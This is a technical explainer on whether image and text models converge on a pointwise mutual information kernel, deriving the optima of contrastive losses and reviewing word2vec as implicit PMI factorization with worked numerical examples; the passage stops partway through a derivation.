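# The pointwise mutual information kernel as the endpoint of representational convergence

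## Events, co-occurrence, kernels and contrastive learning

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called its representation, or embedding. Much of what the network can do depends on which inputs get similar lists. There is some evidence that networks trained only on images and networks trained only on text partly agree on which things are similar, though they have no obvious reason to, and that this agreement grows as the networks improve. If so, one candidate for the endpoint is a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI), a statistic that measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. On this proposal, an ideal image model and an ideal text model would both represent two events as similar to the degree that the events occur together in the world.

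*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from MIT, argues that networks with different training objectives and different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and texts as the shadows that reality casts. Phillip Isola, the senior author, said in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that half the field finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong. The general hypothesis doesn't specify the endpoint of convergence. The paper proposes PMI as "just one concrete candidate", arguing that certain learners in an idealized world all end with the same PMI table. A reader can therefore accept convergence but reject PMI as its endpoint, or accept the PMI result for the idealized world but doubt that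 real models are anywhere near it.

### Representations and kernels

A representation is a function f that assigns a vector to each input. Suppose a toy text model gives "dog" the vector (1, 0) and "wolf" the vector (0.6, 0.8). (Real models use thousands of numbers.) A single coordinate usually has no clear meaning. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), which changes every coordinate but leaves the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, at 0.6.

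Rotating a network's hidden coordinates also need not change the function it computes, provided the adjacent weights are changed to compensate. Karasan (2026) did this to language models in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*. Any measurement that changes under such a rotation depends on the choice of axes. In one arm of the experiment, a common method for counting the important dimensions of a representation gave a different count in 1,141 of 1,200 cases.

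The usual remedy is to compare kernels. A kernel is the table of similarities that a representation assigns to pairs of inputs:

K(x₁, x₂) = ⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. In the toy model the entry for "dog" and "wolf" is 0.6. A second model may have a different number of neurons, which makes a direct comparison of vectors meaningless, but its kernel over the same list of animals is a table of the same size. One can then ask whether both tables put "dog" nearer to "wolf" than to "jellyfish". Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described this to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

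If two sets of vectors in the same space have identical tables of inner products, one set is a rotation or reflection of the other, so a kernel discards only the arbitrary choice of axes. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) considered also ignoring differences that come from stretching and skewing, so that two representations count as equivalent whenever some invertible linear map carries one into the other. They proved that this ignores too much, because once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test examples, such a measure generally gives every representation the same score. Measures that ignore only rotations and reflections, which include reorderings of the neurons, don't have this problem.

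Comparing models of different modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) requires matched items. With a set of captioned photographs, we can build one kernel from the photographs and another from the captions, then compare the entries for the same two items. Huh and colleagues give the example of an apple and an orange on their project page. If the models agree, the similarity between the two words should be close to the similarity between the two pictures. The comparison covers only relations between items, and *Reality and Practice*, a reply to the hypothesis, argues from this that the mathematics does not support the Platonic framing.

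### Events, observations and PMI

Huh and colleagues consider an idealized world whose history is a sequence of discrete events. An event, written z, is a state of the world at some moment, though it can also be a label with no physical meaning. An observation is a record of an event, such as pixels or words. They assume that observation is bijective, so each event has exactly one observation in a given modality and each observation belongs to exactly one event. This is a strong assumption. For example, the word "apple" can describe a red or a green apple, which a photograph would distinguish.

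Two events co-occur when they happen within a fixed window of time. Co-occurrence probabilities come from collecting every pair of moments within that window and counting which events they contain. For example, with a window of one step, the history A, B, B, C has the neighboring pairs A–B, B–B and B–C. Counting each in both orders gives six ordered pairs, so (A, B) has probability 1/6 and (B, B) has probability 2/6. The paper's formula also counts each moment as its own neighbor, which adds weight to an event's pairing with itself. The same procedure works for distance in space or for words in a text.

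PMI then compares the co-occurrence probability with what independence would give:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

The pointwise mutual information of a and b is zero when they occur together exactly as often as they would by chance, positive when they occur together more often, and negative when less often.

Pointwise mutual information is much older than the neural networks to which Huh and colleagues apply it. In *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, Church and Hanks (1990) took the formula from a 1961 text by Robert Fano and used it to help dictionary makers find words that belong together. In 15 million words of Associated Press newswire, "doctors" occurred 1,105 times and "nurses" 241 times. If the two were unrelated, one would expect "nurses" in any given position after "doctors" about 0.02 times in the whole corpus. Church and Hanks found it within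 their five-word window 30 times, roughly 1,700 times the expected number. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio gives a score of 10.7 bits. "Doctor" and "with" scored only 0.96 bits, because "with" is common everywhere. These scores are too high, because the second word can fall in any of four positions in the window. Correcting for this subtracts two bits from every score, which puts "doctor" and "with" slightly below zero.

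Natural logarithms give PMI in nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats, so the 10.7 bits become 7.4 nats. PMI also depends on window size. Church and Hanks noted that small windows pick out fixed phrases such as "bread and butter", while larger ones pick out broader relations of meaning. In a 1988 corpus they counted "doctors" before "nurses" 99 times and the reverse only 10 times, and they kept the difference because it interested them. The co-occurrence distribution behind the PMI kernel ignores order, because a table of inner products from a single representation has to be symmetric.

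### A world with four events

We can check claims about PMI by hand in an example world with only four events, A, B, C and D, each with probability 1/4. A and B are partners, such as a breaking wave and a landing gull, and so are C and D, such as falling snow and a passing skier. Within the chosen window, the joint probability is 0.13 for an event with itself, 0.08 for an event with its partner, and 0.02 for an event with each of the other two. For each event, these sum to 0.13 + 0.08 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.25, which is the event's own probability.

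Under independence every ordered pair would have probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.0625. Dividing by that number and taking natural logarithms gives three values:

| Pair | Probability together | Ratio to chance | PMI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event with itself | 0.13 | 2.08 | 0.732 |
| An event with its partner | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.247 |
| An event with either other event | 0.02 | 0.32 | −1.139 |

Laid out for all pairs, these values form the PMI kernel of the four-event world:

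| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.732 | 0.247 | −1.139 | −1.139 |
| **B** | 0.247 | 0.732 | −1.139 | −1.139 |
| **C** | −1.139 | −1.139 | 0.732 | 0.247 |
| **D** | −1.139 | −1.139 | 0.247 | 0.732 |

The value 0.732 reflects persistence. Near a moment that holds A, another moment holds A 52% of the time, against 25% overall. The partner value, 0.247, reflects a mild attraction, since B turns up near A 32% of the time, against 25% by chance. The value −1.139 reflects avoidance, since C turns up near A only 8% of the time, about a third as often as chance predicts. A negative PMI means only that two things, such as snow and waves, occur together less often than chance predicts, not that they are opposites.

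"Pointwise" refers to the individual entries. Their average, weighted by how often each pair occurs, is the ordinary mutual information between the two members of a pair, about 0.28 nats in this world. This average alone shows that neighboring moments are related, but not which events go together.

### How researchers score agreement

The kernels of two real models are unlikely to be exactly equal, so we need a score for partial agreement. Huh and colleagues mainly use the mutual nearest-neighbor score. For each item, they compute the fraction of its k nearest neighbors in the first representation that are also among its k nearest in the second. The score is the average of this fraction over all items, and it lies between 0 and 1.

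With k = 1 in the four-event world, a model whose kernel is the PMI table makes A and B each other's nearest neighbors, and does the same for C and D. Suppose a second model gives partners a similarity of 5 and all other pairs of distinct events a similarity of 4.9. Its nearest neighbors are the same, so the two models get a perfect score of 1, even though the second barely separates the beach from the ski slope. A third model that put A nearest to C and B nearest to D would score 0 against either of the first two.

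This matters because the PMI claim concerns the values in the table (up to an offset), while the score measures only which items are near each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference by modifying the score so that a shared neighbor counts fully only if both models place it at a similar distance. As this requirement became stricter, agreement between vision and language models weakened, and its rise with model capacity flattened out. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found a compatible result after correcting for the ways a network's width and depth inflate similarity scores. Agreement on local neighborhoods survived the correction, but most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry did not.

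The scores are modest. On 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, with k = 10, Huh and colleagues reached 0.16 between language and vision models, and they left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Back into Plato's Cave* that chance would give about 0.01. They also searched for neighbors in much larger collections, and for one pair of models the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Part of that fall is due to a harder test. The ten nearest items out of 15 million are a far more select group than the ten nearest out of 1,024, and the score held steady when k grew in proportion to the collection. But two models with the same kernel would pass the harder test too. Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share coarse categories but differ in fine detail, which seems a fair reading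 of their results.

Newer measurements have changed the figures but not settled the question. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, scored 0.184 on the Wikipedia benchmark with a small text model, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found 0.143 on the Wikipedia data but more than 0.3 on two collections with cleaner captions, so the captions account for some of the shortfall on Wikipedia. They also found scores of about 0.5 between models of the same modality, which is probably a better reference point for image–text agreement than the theoretical maximum of 1.

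### Positive and negative pairs

The learners in the PMI argument are contrastive, which means they train to tell positive pairs of observations from negative ones. Positive pairs come from the co-occurrence distribution, so both observations fell within the window. The observations in a negative pair are drawn independently. In practice, the designer decides what counts as a positive pair. Balestriero and LeCun give as examples two photographs or two captions of one scene, and two crops of a single photograph.

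In the four-event world, 52 of every 100 positive pairs show the same event twice, 32 show partners, and 16 show events from different partnerships. Among 100 negative pairs, the expected counts are 25, 25 and 50. A wave and a skier come from different partnerships, so a learner that sees them together should guess that the pair is negative, though it will sometimes be wrong. "Negative" refers only to how a pair was drawn, so a negative pair can show the same event twice, as a quarter of them do here.

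The learner gives each pair a score, usually the inner product of the two embeddings. The table of scores is the kernel, so training acts directly on the similarities that researchers later compare. Some systems use two encoders, one for images and one for text, and take a picture with its own caption as a positive pair, so agreement between the modalities is part of the training. The learners of Huh and colleagues each have one encoder and are trained on one modality, so any agreement between an image learner and a text learner has to come from the statistics of the events. For a standard contrastive loss, each learner's target is the PMI of the pair, up to a fixed scale and an offset that may depend on one member of the pair (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning*).

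## What contrastive losses learn at their optimum

Huh and colleagues' argument requires the score that minimizes the contrastive loss to be PMI itself, apart from a harmless offset. A tendency to give related things similar embeddings is not enough. We can find the optimal score by assuming that data are unlimited and that the score can be any function of the pair. A real network is more restricted, because its scores are inner products of vectors with a limited number of coordinates, but training approximates the unrestricted optimum.

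### Sorting pairs into positive and negative

The simplest case is binary noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010. The learner receives one pair at a time, gives it a score s, and uses the logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), to convert s into an estimated probability that the pair is positive. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner assigned to the correct label.

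Suppose that a fraction p_pos of the training pairs are positive. The pair (a, b) then turns up as a positive with probability p_pos P(a, b), and as a negative with probability (1 − p_pos) P(a) P(b). Its contribution to the expected loss is

−p_pos P(a, b) log σ(s) − (1 − p_pos) P(a) P(b) log(1 − σ(s))

Raising s lowers the loss whenever the pair is positive and increases it whenever the pair is negative. These effects balance where the derivative is zero:

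p_pos P(a, b) (1 − σ(s)) = (1 − p_pos) P(a) P(b) σ(s)

Rearranging gives the odds σ(s)/(1 − σ(s)), and the logarithm of those odds is s itself. So the best score is

s(a, b) = PMI(a, b) + log [ p_pos / (1 − p_pos) ]

With equal numbers of positive and negative pairs, the offset is log 1 = 0 and the best score is exactly PMI. In the four-event world, the pair (A, A) occurs 2.08 times as often as it would by chance, so the best classifier gives it a probability of 2.08/3.08 = 0.675 of being positive. The earlier counts, 52 in 100 positives and 25 in 100 negatives, give the same probability, 52/77 = 0.675. For partners such as A and B the probability is 1.28/2.28 = 0.561, and for A and C it is 0.32/1.32 = 0.242.

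If there are four negatives for every positive, the offset becomes log(1/4) = −1.386. The probability for (A, A) falls to 0.342, since most pairs are now negative. But every score in the table falls by the same 1.386, so the differences between scores still equal the differences in PMI.

### Picking the positive out of a list

Most modern systems use a loss called InfoNCE, from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. The learner receives one item, the anchor, and a list of N candidates. One candidate forms a positive pair with the anchor, and the other N − 1 come from the data at random. The learner has to say which is which. It gives candidate bᵢ the probability

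e^(s(a, bᵢ)/τ) / [ e^(s(a, b₁)/τ) + … + e^(s(a, b_N)/τ) ]

where τ is a positive number called the temperature. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer.

Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities. If bᵢ is the positive, the chance of seeing this list is P(bᵢ | a) times the ordinary probabilities P(bⱼ) of all the other candidates. Dividing by the product of all N ordinary probabilities leaves P(bᵢ | a)/P(bᵢ), which equals P(a, bᵢ)/(P(a) P(bᵢ)), the pair's ratio to chance. The correct probability for each candidate is therefore its ratio divided by the sum of the ratios in the list. With anchor A and candidates B and C, the ratios are 1.28 and 0.32, so B gets 1.28/1.60 = 0.8.

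The loss is lowest when the learner's probabilities match the correct ones for every possible list. For any two candidates b and b′, this means that

s(a, b)/τ − s(a, b′)/τ = PMI(a, b) − PMI(a, b′)

This equation fixes only differences between scores with the same anchor. If we add 5 to all of A's scores, the numerator and the denominator of each probability grow by the same factor, and nothing changes. The best score is

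s(a, b) = τ PMI(a, b) + c(a)

where c can be any function of the anchor. Li and colleagues state this as an exact characterization: every score of this form reaches the lowest loss, and no other score does. N does not appear in the formula, and van den Oord and colleagues noted that the number of negatives leaves the optimum unchanged.

The temperature τ sets how much inner products must differ to represent a given difference in PMI. Between B and C as candidates for A, the PMI difference is 0.247 + 1.139 = 1.386 nats, so the inner products must differ by 1.386 at τ = 1 but by only 0.139 at τ = 0.1. A low temperature is useful because many systems scale their embeddings to length 1, which confines inner products to the range from −1 to 1. Scores can then differ by at most 2 nats at τ = 1, compared with 20 at τ = 0.1.

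### From an offset per anchor to a single constant

An offset that varies with the anchor would undermine the convergence claim, because two learners could both reach the lowest loss on the same data and still have different similarity tables. For example, one learner's scores for anchor A could all be 5 higher than the other's. The design of most systems prevents this.

SimCLR learns from images, using two altered copies of the same photograph as a positive pair. It uses the same encoder for both copies, so its score is symmetric: ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = ⟨f(b), f(a)⟩. PMI is also symmetric, so the offset c must satisfy c(a) = c(b). As Huh and colleagues point out, the offset is then a constant.

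However, the step from c(a) = c(b) to a single constant requires positive pairs to link all the items, directly or through intermediaries, as Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022) show in *Contrastive Learning Can Find an Optimal Basis for Approximately View-Invariant Functions*. When two events never co-occur, their ratio to chance is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any factor, so the pair does not constrain the offsets. Suppose that, in the four-event world, the beach events A and B never occur near the ski-slope events C and D. Each event now co-occurs with itself with probability 0.15 and with its partner with probability 0.10. The PMI values within each place are 0.875 and 0.470, but a learner may add one constant to the beach scores and a different one to the ski scores. Events in the two places could then end up with different similarities even though the places have identical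 statistics. This could matter for photographs, since altered copies of two unrelated pictures may never form a positive pair.

Image–text models need another argument, because they have separate encoders for images and captions. CLIP, an image–text model from OpenAI, adds an InfoNCE loss for picking the right caption for an image to one for picking the right image for a caption. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proves that any score minimizing this symmetric loss is PMI plus a constant. PMI minimizes both losses, so any score that minimizes their sum must minimize each of them. Minimizing the caption-picking loss makes the score PMI plus some function of the image, and minimizing the image-picking loss makes it PMI plus some function of the caption. These two functions must therefore be equal for every combination of image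 and caption, which is possible only if both are the same constant. The proof assumes that every combination has positive probability, which again rules out isolated groups. If two models have different temperatures, their optimal inner products differ by a scale factor as well as a constant.

Google's SigLIP is also an image–text model, but it classifies each image–caption pair separately, as binary NCE does. That loss has no free function, and SigLIP has a trainable bias that absorbs the constant. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, treat SimCLR, CLIP and SigLIP as three ways to fit one model, in which the ratio to chance is proportional to the exponential of the inner product. On their account, the methods differ mainly in how well they train. SimCLR and CLIP depend on large batches because InfoNCE compares each positive with the other examples in its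 batch, and a small batch gives a biased picture of the whole data distribution. SigLIP's updates are unbiased at any batch size. The number of negatives can therefore affect how closely a real model approaches PMI, even though it does not affect the target.

A constant offset is mostly harmless because it doesn't change the distances between embeddings. The squared distance between two embeddings is K(a, a) + K(b, b) − 2K(a, b), where K is the inner product, and a constant added to all three terms cancels. The offset does change the angles between embeddings. In the four-event world with τ = 1, an offset of 0.5 gives A and B a cosine similarity of 0.61, and A and C one of −0.52. An offset of 2 changes these to 0.82 and 0.32. The order of A's neighbors stays the same here because every event has the same PMI with itself. If events differed in their PMI with themselves, different offsets could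 produce different neighbors by angle. This matters for the alignment measurements of Huh and colleagues, who scale embeddings to length 1 before looking for neighbors.

### InfoNCE as a bound on mutual information

InfoNCE owes its name to another interpretation. Van den Oord and colleagues argued that the mutual information between the two members of a pair is at least

log N − L

where L is the InfoNCE loss with N candidates. Lowering the loss thus raises a guaranteed minimum for the mutual information. Their derivation relied on an approximation, and Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, gave the first proof without it.

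The bound log N − L cannot exceed log N, however strongly the two members of a pair depend on each other, because the loss L cannot be negative. With N = 64 candidates, the maximum is 4.16 nats.

The bound can be loose even when the mutual information is far below the ceiling. The four-event world has a mutual information of 0.278 nats, and the ceiling with two candidates is log 2 = 0.693. But the best possible loss is 0.558, so the bound is 0.135, about half the true value. With 64 candidates it rises to about 0.273. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the loss estimates a different measure of dependence, a generalization of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays below the mutual information for any finite number of candidates.

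Averaging the trained scores over positive pairs does not give the mutual information, as averaging PMI would, because the scores include a free offset c(a). Ryu and colleagues describe the exponential of the score as giving the ratio to chance only up to an unknown factor for each anchor. If A's scores are all 5 too high, the average is wrong, but the loss is unchanged.

They fix this by adding one more possible answer, that none of the candidates is the positive. For anchor A with candidates B and C, and all three answers equally likely beforehand, the correct probabilities are 1.28/2.60 = 0.49 for B, 0.32/2.60 = 0.12 for C and 1/2.60 = 0.38 for "none". If the learner's ratios were all ten times too large, it would still prefer B to C by four to one, but it would give "none" a probability of only 0.06, which would raise its loss. The extra answer therefore fixes the scale of the ratios,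 so the best score is exactly PMI. With a single candidate, the choice between "positive" and "none" is binary NCE.

Poole and colleagues describe another objective without the free offset, a bound due to Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. Its optimal score is PMI plus 1, but its estimates vary much more from batch to batch than those of InfoNCE.

Ryu and colleagues found that their correction made estimates of mutual information much more accurate but did not improve performance on later tasks when they used it to train representations. They conclude that contrastive learning works because it learns the ratios for individual pairs, not because it measures mutual information well. Their experiments support this, and the four-event world shows how the ratios can change while the mutual information stays the same. If we pair A with C instead of B, and B with D, the mutual information is still 0.278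 nats, but the wave is now paired with the snow in the PMI table. The support for PMI as the endpoint therefore comes from the formula for the best score, and the mutual-information reading of InfoNCE adds little.

### Negatives from another distribution

So far, negatives have followed the same frequencies as the data. This is roughly true when the other examples in a batch serve as negatives, but a designer can choose differently. If InfoNCE candidates come from some other distribution q, then q(b) replaces P(b) in the derivation, and the best score at τ = 1 becomes

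s(a, b) = PMI(a, b) + log [ P(b)/q(b) ] + c(a)

The new term depends on the candidate, so it does not cancel within a list. Items that appear among the negatives more often than in the data get lower scores. For example, word2vec, an early method for learning word embeddings, samples negatives in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, so its target differs from ordinary PMI.

Suppose that in the four-event world we draw A as a negative 40% of the time and each other event 20% of the time. With anchor B and candidates A and C, the correct probability for A drops from 0.8 to 0.67. With a single shared encoder, c(a) must make the table symmetric again, and the score becomes log [ P(a, b)/(q(a) q(b)) ] plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, partners A and B now score log(0.08/0.08) = 0, while C and D score log(0.08/0.04) = 0.693. The events co-occur exactly as before, so the change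 in negative sampling alone has made C and D more similar than A and B.

Van den Oord and colleagues trained a speech model to predict upcoming sound, then measured how well a simple classifier could identify phones, the basic speech sounds, from the model's representation. Accuracy was 64.6% with negatives from a mixture of speakers and 65.5% with negatives from the same speaker as the anchor. When they excluded the anchor's own recording from the negatives, accuracy fell to 57.3% with mixed speakers but only to 64.6% with the same speaker. A plausible explanation is that when most negatives have a different voice, recognizing the voice is enough to reject them, so the score can depend less on which sounds follow which. If all the negatives have the anchor's voice, the voice is equally common among positives and negatives and drops out of the ratio. These accuracies don't measure the kernel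 directly, but they show that the pool of negatives can change which information is easy to extract from a representation.

### Losses that learn the ratio itself

Some contrastive losses have a different target. HaoChen and colleagues proposed the spectral contrastive loss in 2021, and Johnson and colleagues set it beside the standard ones. It uses the inner product K directly, without a logistic function or an exponential. The loss is −2 times the average of K over positive pairs, plus the average of K² over negative pairs. The pair (a, b) contributes

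−2 P(a, b) K + P(a) P(b) K²

Setting the derivative to zero gives K = P(a, b)/(P(a) P(b)), the exponential of PMI. This is the probability of a and b occurring together divided by the probability expected if they were independent. K has no free offset, because adding a constant to it would change the loss.

Johnson and colleagues call this table of ratios the positive-pair kernel. They study positive pairs that consist of two views, which are independently altered copies of one original example z. For such pairs, the ratios are always inner products. Each view a can be assigned a vector with one coordinate for every possible original z, equal to p(a | z) √p(z) / p(a), and the inner product of two such vectors is the pair's ratio to chance. Views that can never come from the same original have an inner product of zero and a PMI of minus infinity.

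The positive-pair kernel also has a simple structure. Imagine a random walk that moves from each event to another with the probability that the two form a positive pair. From A, the walk in the four-event world stays at A with probability 0.52, moves to B with 0.32, and moves to C or D with 0.08 each. Some patterns of values over the events keep their shape when we average them over one step and only shrink by a fixed factor, their eigenvalue. In this world there are four:

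| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| The same value everywhere | 1 |
| Beach events against ski events | 0.68 |
| A against B | 0.2 |
| C against D | 0.2 |

Johnson and colleagues prove that the kernel is a sum over these patterns, weighted by their eigenvalues. For A with itself, the sum is 1 + 0.68 + 0.4 = 2.08. The last term is 0.4 because the pattern that contrasts A with B covers only half of the events, so it needs larger values to have the same overall size. For A with B, the sum is 1 + 0.68 − 0.4 = 1.28, and for A with C it is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. An embedding with only two dimensions would keep the two patterns with the largest eigenvalues, so A and B would be indistinguishable.

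Whether InfoNCE and the spectral loss learn the same thing depends on how we define the kernel. Johnson and colleagues use the exponential of the InfoNCE score, which is a valid kernel because it is also an inner product, though in an infinite-dimensional space. Under this definition, InfoNCE, the logistic loss and the spectral loss all have the ratio to chance as their optimum, up to a constant factor for InfoNCE. In experiments on two synthetic tasks with known kernels, Johnson and colleagues recovered the same patterns from models trained with different losses, although accuracy depended on the form of the model and how strongly they had altered the examples. Li and colleagues object that PMI minimizes the standard loss and does not correspond directly to the positive-pair kernel. They are right if the kernel is the inner product of the embeddings, as Huh and colleagues assume in their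 argument.

The logarithm changes the geometry. In the PMI table, the gap between a partner and an unrelated event is 1.386, almost three times the gap of 0.485 between an event and its partner. In the table of ratios, these gaps are nearly equal, at 0.96 and 0.80. So a spectral learner and an InfoNCE learner trained on the same events would not converge to the same kernel, even with perfect optimization. They would still encode the same co-occurrence statistics, because each table determines the other, and they would rank every event's neighbors in the same order by inner product, because the logarithm preserves order. A nearest-neighbor score based on inner products would therefore show perfect agreement between the two learners, so a high score cannot show that the shared endpoint is PMI rather than some other increasing function of the ratio to chance.

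## Word embeddings as factorizations of a PMI matrix

Researchers showed that PMI was the target of a popular method for learning word embeddings ten years before Huh and colleagues proposed it as an endpoint for image and text models. Words are a convenient test case because we can count how often they occur together, compute their PMI, and compare it with the trained vectors.

Church and Hanks hoped that PMI would replace a slow psychological experiment, in which a few thousand people wrote down a word in response to each of 200 others. For "doctor", the most common answers were "nurse", "sick", "health", "medicine" and "hospital". In the newswire corpus, the words with the highest PMI were "dentists", "nurses", "treating", "treat" and "hospitals". Linguists later used a word's entire row of PMI values as its vector. Two words have similar vectors if they occur near the same words, even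 if they rarely occur near each other.

Each row of the PMI matrix has one entry for every word in the vocabulary. Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, learns much shorter vectors directly from text and never computes PMI. In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) proved that word2vec nevertheless approximates PMI.

### How word2vec arrives at PMI

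Their proof concerns skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), a version of word2vec. SGNS forms positive pairs by pairing each word in a corpus with the words around it. For each positive pair, it creates k negative pairs by keeping the word and replacing its neighbor with a random word from the corpus. Every word has two vectors, a word vector w used when it is the center word and a context vector c used when it is a neighbor. The score of a pair is the inner product w · c.

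Training then works as in binary NCE, with k negatives for every positive. The fraction of pairs that are positive, p_pos, is 1/(k + 1), so the offset from PMI, log [p_pos/(1 − p_pos)], is −log k. The best score is therefore

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

At k = 5 the shift is −log 5 = −1.609, so the best score for partners in the four-event world falls from 0.247 to −1.363.

We can stack the word vectors as the rows of a table W and the context vectors as the rows of a table C. The product WCᵀ contains the score of every word with every context. Writing a large table as a product of two narrower ones is called factorization, and here it is implicit because the program never builds the large table. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary from English Wikipedia had 189,533 words, so the full PMI table would have about 36 billion entries, whereas two tables of 1,000-dimensional vectors contain about 380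 million numbers.

### Word pairs that never occur together

Most of those 36 billion entries are for word pairs that never occur near each other in the corpus. Their PMI is log 0, or minus infinity, which no inner product of finite vectors can equal. Since such a pair appears only as a negative sample, every reduction in its score improves the objective slightly. The score therefore has no optimal value, and its final value depends on when training stops.

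A word pair is often missing from a corpus only because the corpus is too small. Church and Hanks considered two words that each appear ten times per million words. If the words were unrelated, the second would appear at a given distance from the first an average of about 0.0015 times in a corpus of 15 million words, and only about 0.15 times in 1.5 billion. Finding no such pair is therefore little evidence that the words occur together less often than chance would predict.

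Anyone who factorizes the PMI table directly has to put a number in these cells. One option is to add a small number before taking the logarithm. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, add 0.01 to the ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence, which gives unseen pairs a value of −4.6. Another is to enter 0, but then two common words that occur together once can get a lower value than two that never do. Levy and Goldberg prefer positive PMI, which replaces every negative value with 0. They argue that people easily associate "Canada" with "snow" but struggle to name things that Canada lacks.

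Levy and Goldberg report that a shifted version of positive PMI, max(PMI − log k, 0), comes within 0.0001% of the best possible value of the word2vec objective. The true gap is probably much larger. By their formula, the best score for an unrelated pair at k = 5 is −1.609, but shifted positive PMI gives that pair a score of 0, which raises its loss by 54%.

A third option is to treat unseen pairs as missing values. *Word Embeddings as Statistical Estimators* (2023) tested this on artificial text with a 500-word vocabulary, generated from a model whose PMI was known. With 100 dimensions and k = 10, two factorizations of this kind recovered the true shifted PMI about as accurately as word2vec. This is more direct evidence for Levy and Goldberg's account than success on language tasks, because the simulation measured error in the PMI values.

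PMI is also uncertain for pairs that do occur together, if they do so rarely. Fan (2026), in *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings*, derives an approximate variance for the PMI of words a and b:

1/n_ab − 1/n_a − 1/n_b + 2n_ab/(n_a n_b) − 1/N

Here N is the number of text windows, n_a and n_b count the windows containing each word, and n_ab counts the windows containing both. For rare pairs the first term dominates, so the standard error is about 1/√n_ab. The 30 occurrences of "doctors" with "nurses" give an error of about 0.17 nats, while five occurrences would give about 0.45. Church and Hanks ignored pairs with five or fewer occurrences because the scores were unstable. The derivation assumes independent samples, which Fan acknowledges is false for natural text.

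In Fan's simulations, the errors were only 68% to 90% of the predicted size. But the prediction used a different formula from the derived one, adding the terms for the individual words instead of subtracting them and omitting the fourth term. For two words that each appear in 10% of windows and occur together twice as often as expected by chance, these two mistakes alone would make the errors 69% of the predicted size. The derived formula is therefore probably more accurate than the simulations suggest.

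### Too few dimensions

The derivation also lets each score vary independently, which requires enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table. The number needed depends on the data. Korchinski and colleagues study an idealized language in which each word is a combination of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. The ratio to chance is then a product with one factor per attribute, so its logarithm, the PMI, is a sum with one term per attribute. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words, but nine dimensions are enough for the whole PMI table. Real text has no such cutoff, because the eigenvalues of its PMI table are spread over a broad range.

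When there are too few dimensions, errors in some scores are unavoidable, and the objective determines where they go. Pairs with high counts contribute more to it, so word2vec fits frequent pairs more accurately than rare ones. Levy and Goldberg measured how far trained models were from the best possible value of the objective:

| Negatives per positive | 100 dimensions | 500 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
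|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.4% | 29.4% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 39.3% | 36.0% | 7.1% |
| 15 | 7.8% | 6.4% | 6.0% |

More dimensions help, as the theory predicts, though even the largest models fall short by 6% or more. Levy and Goldberg also factorized the shifted positive PMI table by singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the closest table of a given rank and weights errors in all cells equally. SVD did slightly better than word2vec at judging word similarity. On grammatical analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", word2vec reached 62.7% and SVD 44.8%. They suspect the difference comes from the extra weight word2vec gives to frequent pairs, since these analogies depend on common words such as "the" and "had".

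Fan tested the formula on individual scores, using 100-dimensional models trained on the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English. Fan added log k to each inner product, so by Levy and Goldberg's formula the result should have been plain PMI. The best-fitting line was instead

w · c + log k ≈ 0.71 PMI + 1.57 log k + 1.57

Fan compares this with PMI + log k, which counts the shift twice and understates the disagreement. For an unrelated pair at k = 5, the fitted inner product is about +2.5, while the theory gives −1.6. The scores also rose with more negative samples, when they should have fallen.

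This means that we can't recover PMI from the vectors of a small word2vec model by adding back log k. It doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns the optimum with unlimited dimensions. The corpus was also tiny by current standards, and the models solved fewer than 2% of the analogies in a standard test.

### The table that trained embeddings follow

If a model has too few dimensions to reach PMI, we would like to know which approximation it learns. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answer this for a simplified version of word2vec. Its scores start near zero, so they replace the logistic loss with its quadratic approximation there:

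log(1 + e⁻ˣ) ≈ log 2 − x/2 + x²/8

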